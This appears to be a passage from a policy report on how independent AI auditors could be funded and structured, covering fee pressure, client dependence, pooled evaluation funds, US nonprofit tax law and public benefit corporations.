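Evaluators can still face considerable pressure when result-dependent fees are banned. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe that its next contract, or its continued access to models, depends on favourable findings. The danger grows when a developer can shop around, as sellers of securities did among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The developer can then hire the evaluator with a record of mild reports, without asking anyone to change one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for safeguards against such shopping.

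A nonprofit can charge developers too, within tax limits on fee income. According to *Our funding*, the research group Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, but some comes from government agencies, energy and investment firms, and large AI companies such as Google. A reader of its work on Google would need to know how much of its funding came from Google.

### Limits on dependence on one client

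Accountants have a numerical test for reliance on one client. Brundage and colleagues call a client's fees "material" if they are large enough to make a reasonable observer doubt the auditor's independence. The benchmark is typically 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. The American state laws on AI auditing set no such limit, but an evaluator could adopt one itself.

Limits on the share of fees that one client can supply are difficult for a specialist evaluator to meet. If all clients pay equal fees, the evaluator needs at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent of the total, and at least eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. Six clients would each supply 16.7 per cent, and seven would each supply 14.3 per cent.

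Few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator might have only four of them as clients. If each supplied 15 per cent of its fees, the evaluator would have to find the other 40 per cent elsewhere. If each paid $2 million, that 40 per cent would be about $5.3 million. A 10 per cent limit on each client's share would raise the amount needed from other clients to $12 million, more than the $8 million the evaluator earned from its main work.

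Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit for this reason. They add that a firm could meet the existing benchmarks more easily by serving other AI companies or doing work other than audits. However, a higher limit would let firms depend more on the developers they audit, while outside work would take scarce specialists away from the most capable models. Selling advice to those developers would not help, because it would raise their share of the firm's income and could bar the firm from auditing the systems it had advised on.

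A large accountancy or consulting firm would pass the test easily, since a $2 million client is a tiny part of its business. The limit therefore favours big, diversified firms over specialists, whatever their legal form.

For a nonprofit, the result depends on whether the rule counts total income or only fees. Suppose a charity receives $9 million in donations and $1 million for its only audit. The client supplies 10 per cent of the charity's income but 100 per cent of its fees. The share of total income better measures how badly the charity would suffer if the client left, but a rule copied from accounting would count only fees. Neither measure would include free credits unless the evaluator gave them a cash value.

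### Government contracts

Governments already pay some outside evaluators. METR, for example, has a contract with the European AI Office to provide technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. In the United States, FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that a federal testing body chose the private company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Government work is open to companies as well as nonprofits.

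A contract with a government agency gives the evaluator a customer other than the developer. If the agency can demand access to a model, the evaluator also depends less on the developer's goodwill. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, endorsed more federal support for independent auditors. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* lists research funding, datasets, computing and help with access among possible forms of support.

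The agency then decides which risks matter and may decide what the evaluator can publish. A change of government can end a programme, and officials who want their country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome a harsh report. Outside evaluators may also receive only modest sums, because governments can hire their own testers. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, when METR had between 21 and 50 employees.

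### Insurers

An insurer that covers losses from AI failures has a financial reason to want accurate reports, because it pays when an evaluator overlooks a serious fault. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider insurers "natural principals" for auditing services. An insurer could hire the evaluator itself or make an audit a condition of cover. Fortune gives the example of a policy protecting a business that relies on an AI model for key processes.

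This market has trouble getting started. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, which makes it difficult to offer policies that cover them. Without the policies, insurers have little reason to pay for the evaluations that would help to price them. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their cover, which would remove their need to measure those risks. Koivula and Tlaie add that, unlike car accidents, failures of general-purpose AI could be global and affect many policies at once. They think strong liability laws would have to come first.

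Even a working market would cover only part of the danger. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has little financial reason to care whether a failure would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. The insurer may also want to keep the evaluator's report from its competitors.

So far, one insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has acted as a donor, giving money to AVERI. Brundage told Fortune that the company values auditing as a way to check compliance with standards it is writing. A nonprofit can accept such a gift, and both nonprofits and companies can charge insurers fees. If an insurer wanted a share of the evaluator's growth, the evaluator would have to be a company.

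### Random assignment and central payment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

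The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations. The researchers left 240 plants in the existing system and put 233 into a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies re-checked a random selection of the auditors' reports.
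- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reporting.

Auditors under the existing system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limit. The new system also led plants to reduce their pollution.

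The experiment shows that auditors respond to how the system hires, pays and checks them. Because the researchers made several changes together, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment. The re-checks may have mattered a great deal, since an auditor who expects a second measurement knows that a made-up first one could be exposed. A fund that changed only who pays the auditor might achieve less.

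The result is also easier to apply to some AI evaluations than to others. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit. Another team can rerun a test of hacking ability if it has the same model and settings. A judgement about whether a developer's staff feel free to report safety problems is harder to repeat, and there is no agreed figure to compare it with, so there is no reliable way to award a bonus for accuracy.

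### Proposals for a pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators on behalf of the whole industry. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the figures they used in 2025, spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company would produce contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million each. They compared these amounts with the audit fees of large listed companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and supply the first capital.

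Contributing to that fund would be voluntary, so a developer unhappy with its reports could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require payment instead. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still needs the company to top up the trust.

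In their design, one body decides which IVOs are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator handles the money and assignments. An evaluation would proceed as follows:

1. The developer pays a fee in advance, based on the expected workload and the complexity of the assessment.
2. Qualified IVOs bid for the work by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the proposed methods and the evidence they need.
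3. An allocation committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules rejects bids that are technically weak or insecure, then compares the prices of the rest. It may also rotate the work among qualified bidders.
4. The developer may object if the chosen IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection and delivering the final assessment.

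The IVO receives no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund also keeps a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting systems after repairs. Neither the companies that pay nor the original evaluators can block its use. The reserve could pay for independent re-checks like those Gujarat's auditors faced, if the administrator used it routinely, without waiting for complaints.

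In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a related institution, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, in work for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation. It would provide accreditation as well as funding. Kalkar and colleagues quote Garcia and Siegel Singh's warning that evaluators competing for repeat business have an incentive to present results in a "favorable light rather than the most accurate" one.

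An organisation with any legal form could receive money from such a fund. Kalkar and colleagues expect IVOs to range from established firms to individual consultants, and the selection criteria they propose concern competence, security and conflicts of interest. The fund would therefore remove one reason to choose a particular form, since neither donors nor investors would have to pay for each evaluation. A new evaluator would still need start-up money before it could qualify for assignments. The proposed fund includes time-limited grants for training, shared methods and new entrants, which could reduce that need.

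### Cost, capture and delay

The cost looks manageable for the largest developers. Four companies paying $10 million to $50 million each would raise $40 million to $200 million. Even $40 million is about three times what AVERI sought for two years of work. A fixed fee would burden smaller companies more, so Kalkar and colleagues recommend a sliding scale. But their fund would also have to pay for a registry, appeals, security checks and financial audits, and they do not estimate the total. American law already requires this kind of payment in accounting, where a levy funds oversight of public companies' auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor.

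A pool replaces dependence on developers with dependence on the administrator. An evaluator that received all its work from the fund could lose all its income if it disagreed with the allocation committee about methods. A 15 per cent limit would have to apply to the share of work concerning each developer, because the fund would be the only payer. Developers would also have a strong reason to influence the committee's appointments and rules.

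Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding companies and IVOs from the administrator's governance, having a public body approve its budget and fees, and publishing an annual audit of its accounts. Yet they place the administrator under the same body that grants and revokes IVO status. Separate governance helps, but one institution would still greatly influence both an evaluator's licence and its income. The clearinghouse would also combine accreditation and funding, so its governing rules would need to protect evaluators that criticise it from losing both.

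Delay may be the hardest problem to solve. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to figures cited by Kalkar and colleagues, and the findings they propose would apply only to the version tested. If bidding, selection and objections took three months, the developer might replace the model before the evaluation began. The administrator could save time by assigning an IVO to each developer for a fixed term, before any release. But the IVO and the developer would then have longer to become comfortable with each other, so the administrator would have to rotate assignments, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend.

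The fund is also years away at best. It needs legislation, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies it relies on do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028, and an evaluator that carries out the first of them will have to charge the developer or find donors to cover the cost.

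## Setting up as a tax-exempt nonprofit

Section 501(c)(3) status exempts most of an evaluator's income from federal tax and, for nearly every exempt purpose, lets American donors deduct their gifts. In return, the law restricts what the organisation does, whom it benefits and how it earns money. The limits on earning money matter most to auditors, because old tax decisions on product testing suggest that a nonprofit funded mainly by audits for developers might not qualify.

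### Incorporation and the tax application

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, decides whether a nonprofit is exempt. Founders normally take these steps:

1. They file a charter with a state, often Delaware or the state where they will work.
2. They appoint directors, who adopt bylaws and a conflict-of-interest policy.
3. They apply to the IRS on Form 1023, describing the planned activities in detail and estimating income and spending.
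4. On the same form, they choose the category that would make the organisation a public charity and keep it from being a private foundation, which faces stricter rules.
5. They register with charity officials in the states where they will raise money.

The main tax regulation, the IRS's *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019), requires a charter to limit the organisation to exempt purposes and dedicate its assets to them. Founders may copy the broad wording of the tax code itself. If they write anything broader, such as "any lawful business, including AI auditing", the organisation does not qualify for exemption, even if all its actual work is charitable.

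The IRS usually takes months to decide on an application. If the founders apply within about 27 months of incorporating, approval normally dates back to incorporation, so early donors can still deduct their gifts. After approval, no more than an insubstantial part of the organisation's activities may fall outside its exempt purposes.

### Research and education as exempt purposes

Most evaluators would do best to apply as scientific or educational organisations, because gifts for either purpose are deductible. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* notes that there is little guidance on what counts as scientific, and reduces the regulation to whether the activity is scientific, whether it is research, and whether it is in the public interest.

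An organisation's research can meet the public-interest condition if it makes the results available to everyone on equal terms, does the work for the federal government or a state, or publishes findings that benefit the public. The regulation excludes the ordinary testing and inspection of products that companies do in the course of business. METR's published trial of how AI tools affect programmers is clearly research. A fixed set of tests that an evaluator runs on each new model, with the results going only to the developer, looks more like ordinary product testing.

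An educational organisation may instruct the public on useful subjects. It may also argue for a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Public reports on AI risks and courses for auditors would fit this description.

An organisation that does research only for its creators does not qualify as scientific unless those creators are 501(c)(3) organisations, so developers without that status could not set up an exempt laboratory to work only for them. Offering software can also put an exemption at risk. In *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), the IRS denied exemption to a nonprofit that offered research software and school programmes. The agency regarded designing and distributing the software as routine product development. It also objected that users could keep their results private and that commercial laboratories benefited substantially.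 The letter is not a precedent, but an evaluator whose main work is a testing platform for developers could face the same objections.

### The Underwriters' Laboratories case

The tax code lists "testing for public safety" as a separate exempt purpose. Congress created it for organisations unlike AI evaluators and attached a serious disadvantage, although the phrase seems to describe AI evaluation well.

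Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) tests products for fire and other hazards. Fire insurers financed its predecessor in 1901, when electric lighting was creating new risks. By the late 1930s UL was a nonprofit that had never paid a dividend. Nearly all its income came from manufacturers, who paid for each test whether or not the product passed. UL put its label on products that met its standards and did not announce which ones failed. It claimed that its 1937 net income of $183,339 was exempt from tax.

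In *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942), the United States Board of Tax Appeals rejected the claim of Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) to tax exemption. Murdock dissented. He was impressed by UL's broad service to the public and would have treated its work as charitable. Judge Minton upheld the Board's decision on appeal in 1943. He called UL's work "science for the sake of business" and found that it mainly served the insurers who controlled UL and the manufacturers who paid it, with only incidental benefit to the public. Thirteen of UL's 15 trustees were officers of fire insurance companies.

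UL had several features that people now recommend for AI auditors. It had no owners, its fees did not depend on the results, and insurers with a stake in accurate tests oversaw it. The court still denied UL an exemption because eligibility depended on who benefited from the tests, whether or not the testing was honest.

Congress responded in 1954 by adding testing for public safety to the list of exempt purposes, according to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-27* (2025). Donors to an organisation in this category cannot deduct their gifts from income, estate or gift tax. A private foundation cannot count a grant for such testing towards the charitable payments it must make each year, and the grant exposes it to a penalty tax. An evaluator that depends on foundations should therefore avoid the category if it can qualify as scientific or educational.

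### IRS rulings on testing for manufacturers

The IRS has applied the 1954 category narrowly. Three of its revenue rulings, which explain how tax law applies to a particular set of facts, concern nonprofits that test products.

The IRS approved tax exemption for an organisation that tested equipment for pleasure boats in *Rev. Rul. 65-61* (1965). Boat builders and marine insurers sponsored the organisation, and manufacturers submitted stoves, fuel tanks and other equipment voluntarily. It served any manufacturer, published its standards and charged no more than its costs.

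In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS refused exemption to a nonprofit that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies. The companies needed the tests to get their drugs approved, chose which drugs to test and provided all the organisation's income. Scientific journals were free to publish the results, but the IRS still considered the work a service to the companies. It added that a drug awaiting approval was not yet a consumer product.

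In *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978), the IRS also denied tax exemption to a nonprofit that certified cargo containers. Certification was voluntary, but ports could delay or refuse containers that lacked it. The IRS concluded that certification mainly served manufacturers and shippers. It also noted that businesses used the containers and that the standards chiefly protected the workers who handled them.

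AI auditing is closer to the two cases where exemption was refused than to the boat tester's. A chatbot that individuals pay to use may count as a consumer product, but developers also sell AI to businesses, and a frontier audit may cover unreleased models and the company's own governance. Illinois's compulsory audit resembles the drug tests because the developer pays for work it needs to comply with the law. California's voluntary scheme would resemble container certification if customers or insurers came to expect a designated auditor's approval. Publishing the audit would help the case for exemption, but the drug ruling shows that this may not be enough.

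An AI auditor could answer that its main purpose is to protect people who never bought the product, and that developers benefit only incidentally. It might also argue that its work lessens the burdens of government, which the main regulation lists as a charitable purpose. That argument would be stronger if a state appointed and paid the auditor than if a developer hired it. The rulings are decades old and concern physical goods, so the outcome is uncertain. Founders who expect to sell audits should describe them in the application and wait for the IRS's answer before they depend on that income.

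### When fees are taxable and when they endanger exemption

A 501(c)(3) organisation may charge for its work. The fees are normally free of income tax if the work itself, and not just the money it raises, contributes substantially to the organisation's exempt purpose. Income from a business that the organisation carries on regularly and that does not contribute in this way is unrelated business income, and the organisation pays the 21 per cent corporate rate on the profit. It must file a tax return, Form 990-T, once its gross income from all unrelated businesses reaches $1,000 in a year.

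Drug trials at universities illustrate the distinction. University of Arizona's *Clinical Trials* explains that tests on hospital patients who have the disease in question are related to a university's purpose, so the income is not taxable. Income from tests that merely help a manufacturer meet federal requirements is taxable, a point UC Davis' *Clinical Trial/Drug Test Agreements* bases on the 1968 drug ruling. The nonprofit in that ruling did little besides such testing, but a university keeps its exemption because the testing is a small part of what it does.

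Suppose an evaluator receives $9 million a year in donations for published research and $1 million for a confidential compliance audit that costs $800,000 to carry out. It would owe about $42,000 in tax on the $200,000 profit, which it could afford, and it would probably keep its exemption. If it instead earned $9 million from confidential audits and received $1 million for research, it would look much like UL in the 1930s and might lose the exemption.

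The regulation sets no percentage at which business activity puts the exemption at risk. It allows even a substantial business if the business furthers the exempt purpose, but it denies exemption to an organisation whose primary purpose is an unrelated business. A paid evaluation is therefore safer if it answers a research question and the evaluator may publish the methods and findings. Evaluators usually want the right to publish anyway, to protect their independence.

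Setting the price is harder. California's SB 813 allows a designated auditor to charge reasonable market rates, but the 1943 court treated UL's "ample" fees as a sign that it was operating for profit. The boat tester won approval with fees that only covered its costs. But a fee far below the market rate subsidises the developer. An exempt auditor's best course is probably to recover its full costs, including overheads, and keep evidence that its price is within the market range.

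### The public support test

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation. Congress imposed extra taxes and restrictions on private foundations in 1969, so evaluators generally want to be public charities. An evaluator that does research or education usually has to qualify as a public charity based on where its money comes from.

Under the main test, an organisation must receive at least one-third of its support from governments, public charities and the general public, measured over five years. The IRS's *§ 1.170A–9* (2014) counts a private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2 per cent of total support, and treats a donor and certain relatives and related businesses as one donor. If total support is $100,000, for example, only the first $2,000 from each donor counts, as Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains. The limit applies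 to gifts from private foundations but not to gifts from publicly supported charities, according to The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not for profits*.

The table shows the calculation for an evaluator that raises $50 million over five years. Up to $1 million from each private donor can count, and none of the small donors gives more than that.

| Source | Amount given | Amount that counts | Amount that counts if a third private foundation replaces the public charity |
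|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation A | $20 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Private foundation B | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Public charity, or third private foundation | $12 million | $12 million | $1 million |
| Small donors | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Total | $50 million | $22 million (44%) | $11 million (22%) |

The evaluator needs about $16.7 million in public support to reach one-third. With the same budget and work, it passes comfortably with the public charity's grant and fails without it. The 2 per cent limit would still apply to a wealthy donor who gave the charity $12 million on the understanding that it would pass the money to the evaluator. Evaluators that receive money through pooled funds, as METR does, therefore need to know whether the fund or a donor chose them.

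An organisation that fails the one-third test may still qualify under the facts and circumstances test. At least 10 per cent of its support must be public, which here means $5 million, and it must have a continuing programme to attract more. The IRS then considers the organisation as a whole. It looks favourably on a wide range of donors, a board that represents the public or has expertise in the field, and research that universities or the public use widely. An evaluator with 22 per cent public support, an active fundraising programme and well-known publications would have a reasonable case. An evaluator closer to 10 per cent would need stronger evidence on the other factors.

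The evaluator may also leave out an unusually large and unexpected gift if it came from a disinterested donor who was attracted by the organisation's public support. If foundation A's $20 million qualified in the version without the public charity, the total would fall to $30 million and the limit per donor to $600,000. The other two foundations would then count for $1.2 million and the small donors for $8 million, which makes $9.2 million, or 30.7 per cent, still short of one-third. It would also be hard to call a grant unexpected if the foundation renewed it every year.

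For its first five years, a new organisation only has to show that it can reasonably be expected to pass the public support test, which gives it time to broaden its support. An established public charity becomes a private foundation if it fails both the one-third test and the fallback for two years in a row. It then has to file a different annual return and pay tax on its investment income.

The one-third test leaves fees from exempt work out of both sides of the calculation, but an organisation that receives almost all its support from such fees fails automatically. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes an alternative test that does count these fees. It requires an organisation to receive more than one-third of its support from gifts and fees from exempt work, and no more than one-third from investments and unrelated business. However, the Illinois CPA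 Society notes that earned income from each payer counts only up to $5,000 or 1 per cent of the year's support, whichever is greater.

That limit makes public charity status almost impossible for a specialist auditor funded by fees. If four developers supplied all of an auditor's $10 million annual income, only $100,000 from each would count, for a total of 4 per cent of its income. The auditor would need at least 34 clients to qualify on fees alone, about three times the number required by the strictest accounting benchmark for reliance on one client.

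Testing for public safety avoids this difficulty, because an organisation in that category is never a private foundation, even if few people pay for it. For a laboratory that is funded by fees and does not need donations, this advantage may outweigh the loss of tax-deductible gifts. But the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990) (2025)* (2025) let an organisation claim the category only if the IRS has already ruled that testing for public safety is its primary work, so an evaluator that failed the other tests could not switch to it without that ruling.

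### Private benefit and pay

A 501(c)(3) organisation must serve the public, and any benefit to particular people or companies must be incidental. This rule against private benefit is wider than the non-distribution constraint because it also covers outsiders.

The main regulation gives an example relevant to founders who own a related company. A nonprofit teaches a training programme that its president developed. The president's company owns the programme, sets the tuition fees, receives royalties and will take over any new course materials if the licence ends. The nonprofit does not qualify, even if the royalties are reasonable, because the whole arrangement benefits the president and the company. An evaluator that only ran tests licensed from its founder's company on similar terms would have the same problem.

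Exempt organisations may pay staff market salaries, and can justify them by comparison with what similar employers, including businesses, offer for similar work. Directors protect themselves if those with no personal interest in the pay approve it in advance, rely on comparable figures and record their reasons. An insider who receives too much must repay the excess and owes a penalty tax on it. Organisations also owe a 21 per cent tax on an employee's pay above $1 million a year, so paying a researcher $1.4 million would add $84,000 in tax.

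The IRS can also revoke the exemption, but under the regulation, prompt correction counts in the organisation's favour. In one example, an organisation loses its exemption after its board knowingly lets the chief executive spend the organisation's money on personal expenses. In another, a board discovers that it sold a building too cheaply to the chief executive's company. It dismisses the chief executive, tries to recover the loss and tightens its procedures before the IRS investigates, and the organisation keeps its exemption.

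### Lobbying

An AI evaluator organised as a 501(c)(3) may support or oppose a bill as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities. Lobbying includes asking legislators to vote for a compulsory audit bill, or urging the public to ask them. It generally does not include publishing a balanced study of audit laws. The organisation may not support or oppose any candidate for public office.

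Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose to be judged by a spending limit instead. The limit is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, plus a percentage of any further spending that falls in stages, with a cap of $1 million a year. An evaluator that spent $10 million on its exempt purposes could spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, including no more than a quarter of that limit on urging the public to contact legislators.

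An organisation whose main goal requires new legislation, and which campaigns for it, does not qualify under section 501(c)(3), even if it spends little on lobbying. It may qualify as a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), but donors generally cannot deduct their gifts to it. An institute that promotes auditing can reduce the risk of not qualifying under section 501(c)(3) by also working on standards, research and voluntary audits.

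### Public filings and state supervision

Most 501(c)(3) organisations file Form 990 with the IRS every year. It shows their income, spending, directors and the pay of senior staff, and anyone may ask for a copy. An organisation that fails to file for three years in a row loses its exemption automatically.

Readers learn less from the form about who funds an evaluator. The IRS requires 501(c)(3) organisations to report the names of their larger contributors, but a public charity, unlike a private foundation, may remove those names from the public copy. An evaluator with few donors could therefore have to reveal more about them if it fails the public support test and becomes a private foundation. A reader who wants to know whether a developer's staff or shareholders support a public charity must usually rely on the charity's voluntary disclosures.

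The state attorneys general who oversee charities can demand records, sue directors who misuse charitable money, and ask a court to remove those directors or close the organisation. They can also challenge asset transfers made on unfair terms. Most states require charities to register before they ask residents for donations, so an evaluator that raises money nationally may have to register in dozens of states.

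This supervision deals mainly with money and loyalty. An attorney general may act if a founder spends donations on a house, but is much less likely to notice that an evaluator has become too lenient with developers. The board has to guard against such leniency, but *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) warns that self-perpetuating boards may leave nonprofits with a severe accountability problem. Fixed terms and public conflict-of-interest disclosures can help, but the founders have to put them in place.

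### Fiscal sponsors, trade associations and British charities

An organisation can start sooner under a fiscal sponsor. In the most common arrangement, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the staff and takes a percentage of donations for administration. The project doesn't need its own IRS application, and donors can deduct their gifts from the start. Its donations also count in the sponsor's public support calculation, so one large foundation grant may be less of a problem than it would be for a small independent charity.

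The sponsor must control the money and make sure it serves the sponsor's exempt purposes. The sponsor may therefore overrule the project's leaders on a contract or publication, and it carries the legal risk if a test goes wrong. The founders should agree in advance on how the project may leave and which charity can receive its money, data and software. Alternatively, the project can have its own legal entity and receive grants from the sponsor. That entity can sign contracts and register as an auditor, but it has to arrange its own payroll, insurance and tax filings.

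Trade associations and similar business groups can be exempt under section 501(c)(6). They may lobby much more freely than charities, and companies can often deduct their dues as business expenses, but nobody can deduct a payment to them as a charitable gift. UL also claimed this exemption in 1943 and lost. Under the Treasury regulation that Minton quoted, such an association should improve conditions for a whole line of business, and should not sell particular services to individuals or run a business that others usually run for profit. An association of AI developers could write shared testing standards, but one that mainly sold audits to its members would probably be denied the exemption for the same reason as UL. A trade association would also be a poor choice for an independent auditor, since the companies it assessed would be its members and might elect its board.

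In England and Wales, an evaluator can become a charity if all its purposes are charitable and it benefits the public. Advancing education or science qualifies, but a research charity must share useful findings with the public. The law has no equivalent of the American public support test, so a charity can depend on one foundation without moving into a less favourable tax category. The Charity Commission, a specialist regulator, publishes charities' accounts and trustees' names, and can investigate charities and suspend trustees.

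Trustees of English charities usually serve without pay, so a salaried founder normally runs the organisation without a vote on the board. This makes the board more independent of management than American law requires. A charity may sell services that directly advance its purposes, but it usually puts larger commercial activities into a subsidiary. American donors generally cannot deduct direct gifts to a British charity, so the form is less attractive to an evaluator that expects most of its money from the United States.

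| Form | Tax relief for donors | Rule on sources of support | Position on paid audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3), research or education | Yes | Must pass a public support test to avoid private foundation status | Safest as a small activity or as published research |
| 501(c)(3), testing for public safety | No | None | IRS rulings favour consumer products and fees at cost |
| Project within a fiscal sponsor | Yes, through the sponsor | The sponsor must meet its own test | The sponsor takes on the contract and tax risk |
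| 501(c)(6) trade association | Not as charitable gifts | None | Selling audits to individual members endangers exemption |
| Charity in England and Wales | Yes, for British taxpayers | None equivalent | Must advance the charity's purposes or usually go through a subsidiary |

### Limits on growth and the protection of assets

A 501(c)(3) evaluator can match a company's salaries if it has the money, but it cannot offer shares. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that the lack of equity investors makes it much harder for nonprofits that develop AI to raise capital, and may make it harder for them to attract the best researchers. Capital is less of a problem for evaluators, which do not have to train frontier models and can sometimes raise large sums from donors, as METR has. But evaluators compete with developers for staff, so the concern about recruitment applies fully to them.

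Raising capital is harder when an evaluator needs to spend heavily before it can show results. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Which Legal Structure Is Right for My Social Enterprise?* (2019) warns that charitable funding can be too small, cautious or inflexible for organisations with large upfront costs. An evaluator might face such costs if it built a secure testing facility or a commercial monitoring product. A nonprofit can borrow, but a lender will want evidence of future income, which a new evaluator may lack.

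When an organisation is a tax-exempt nonprofit, neither investors nor founders can take what donors have paid for. This protection is most valuable for assets that last, such as confidential test questions, software, records of past incidents and the organisation's name. It does little to keep the staff, who may be worth more than all of these. If a dozen researchers resign to start a company, the nonprofit keeps its test questions but may no longer be able to use them well.

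An evaluator that relies on donations and publishes most of its work therefore gains a great deal from 501(c)(3) status. One that expects to rely on fees from confidential audits gains much less, because donors' deductions hardly matter to it and its exemption would be in doubt. The tax saving is also small. On $10 million of fees and a 5 per cent surplus, federal corporate tax would be $105,000 a year. The evaluator could still incorporate as a nonprofit under state law, pay that tax and ban the distribution of profits in its charter. After the 1943 decision, UL was in that position, as a nonprofit that owed tax like any other company.

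## Setting up as a company or public benefit corporation, or becoming one

An evaluator that earns its income from confidential audits gains little from tax exemption, and one that wants to build software may need more money than donors will give. Either can set up as an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares, give shares to its staff and take on any lawful work without having to show the IRS that the work serves the public. However, its shareholders will want their money back and may sell to a buyer whom readers of its reports would not trust.

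### What an ordinary company offers and risks

Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* explains that American start-ups typically organise as Delaware corporations because of tax, investors' expectations and lower transaction costs. Founders can form one within days and offer staff shares, which start-ups traditionally use to compete with large technology companies for talent. An evaluator's shares may be less attractive than a frontier developer's, because they are worth little until the company is sold or pays dividends.

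Outside investment lets a company spend money it has not yet earned. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year in fees and keeps 10 per cent as surplus. It would need 20 years to save $10 million for a new monitoring product. An investor could supply the money at once in exchange for 20 per cent of the shares, which would value the company at $50 million. But if the investor hopes to make ten times its money, the company would have to become worth $500 million. An audit practice with $5 million a year in fees is unlikely to reach that value, so the investor will probably press it to sell products.

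Investors usually recover their money when another company buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange. Listing adds pressure for profit, which critics blame for lower standards at the credit rating agency Moody's. The likely buyers of an AI evaluator include the developers it assesses and the technology companies that own parts of them. Microsoft, for example, held 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026). If Microsoft bought an evaluator, the Illinois ban on financial interests might not stop the evaluator from auditing OpenAI, but few readers would regard the audit as independent.

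Smaller investments can also cause problems. Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for strategic reasons, such as getting early access to new technology or learning about possible partners. An evaluator is an attractive target for such investment because it may see several rivals' unreleased models. It can refuse investment from companies it assesses, as Apollo does, and its shareholders can agree not to sell to those companies without the board's consent. That agreement no longer protects the evaluator if those with the power to waive it decide to do so.

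Directors of an ordinary company may also be unable to refuse an unsuitable buyer, because Delaware's Revlon doctrine sometimes requires them to accept the highest bid. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professor Jens Dammann said he was fairly confident that the doctrine did not apply to PBCs, although no court had decided the point. If he is right, a PBC's directors could reject a developer's offer and accept a lower one from an independent buyer. This may be the most useful difference between the two forms for an evaluator.

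### Delaware's PBC law, clause by clause

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules for PBCs in sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law. Section 361 applies the rest of that law to PBCs except where these sections differ from it. Shareholders therefore elect the board in the usual way, and investors can buy the same kinds of shares as in any other company.

Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the shareholders. The wording matters because, as Dammann told Engadget, a company with a very broad benefit can defend any decision. "Benefiting humanity through safer technology" would rule out almost nothing, while "Giving the public accurate information about the risks of AI systems" would at least make it awkward to withhold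 an adverse finding. Under sections 362 and 364, people who acquire shares must generally be told that the company is a PBC.

The central rule is in section 365. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The section does not say how much weight each deserves. It then protects directors in several ways:

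- They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated benefit.
- A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".
- Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in making that decision.
- Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the company can generally excuse that director from paying damages.

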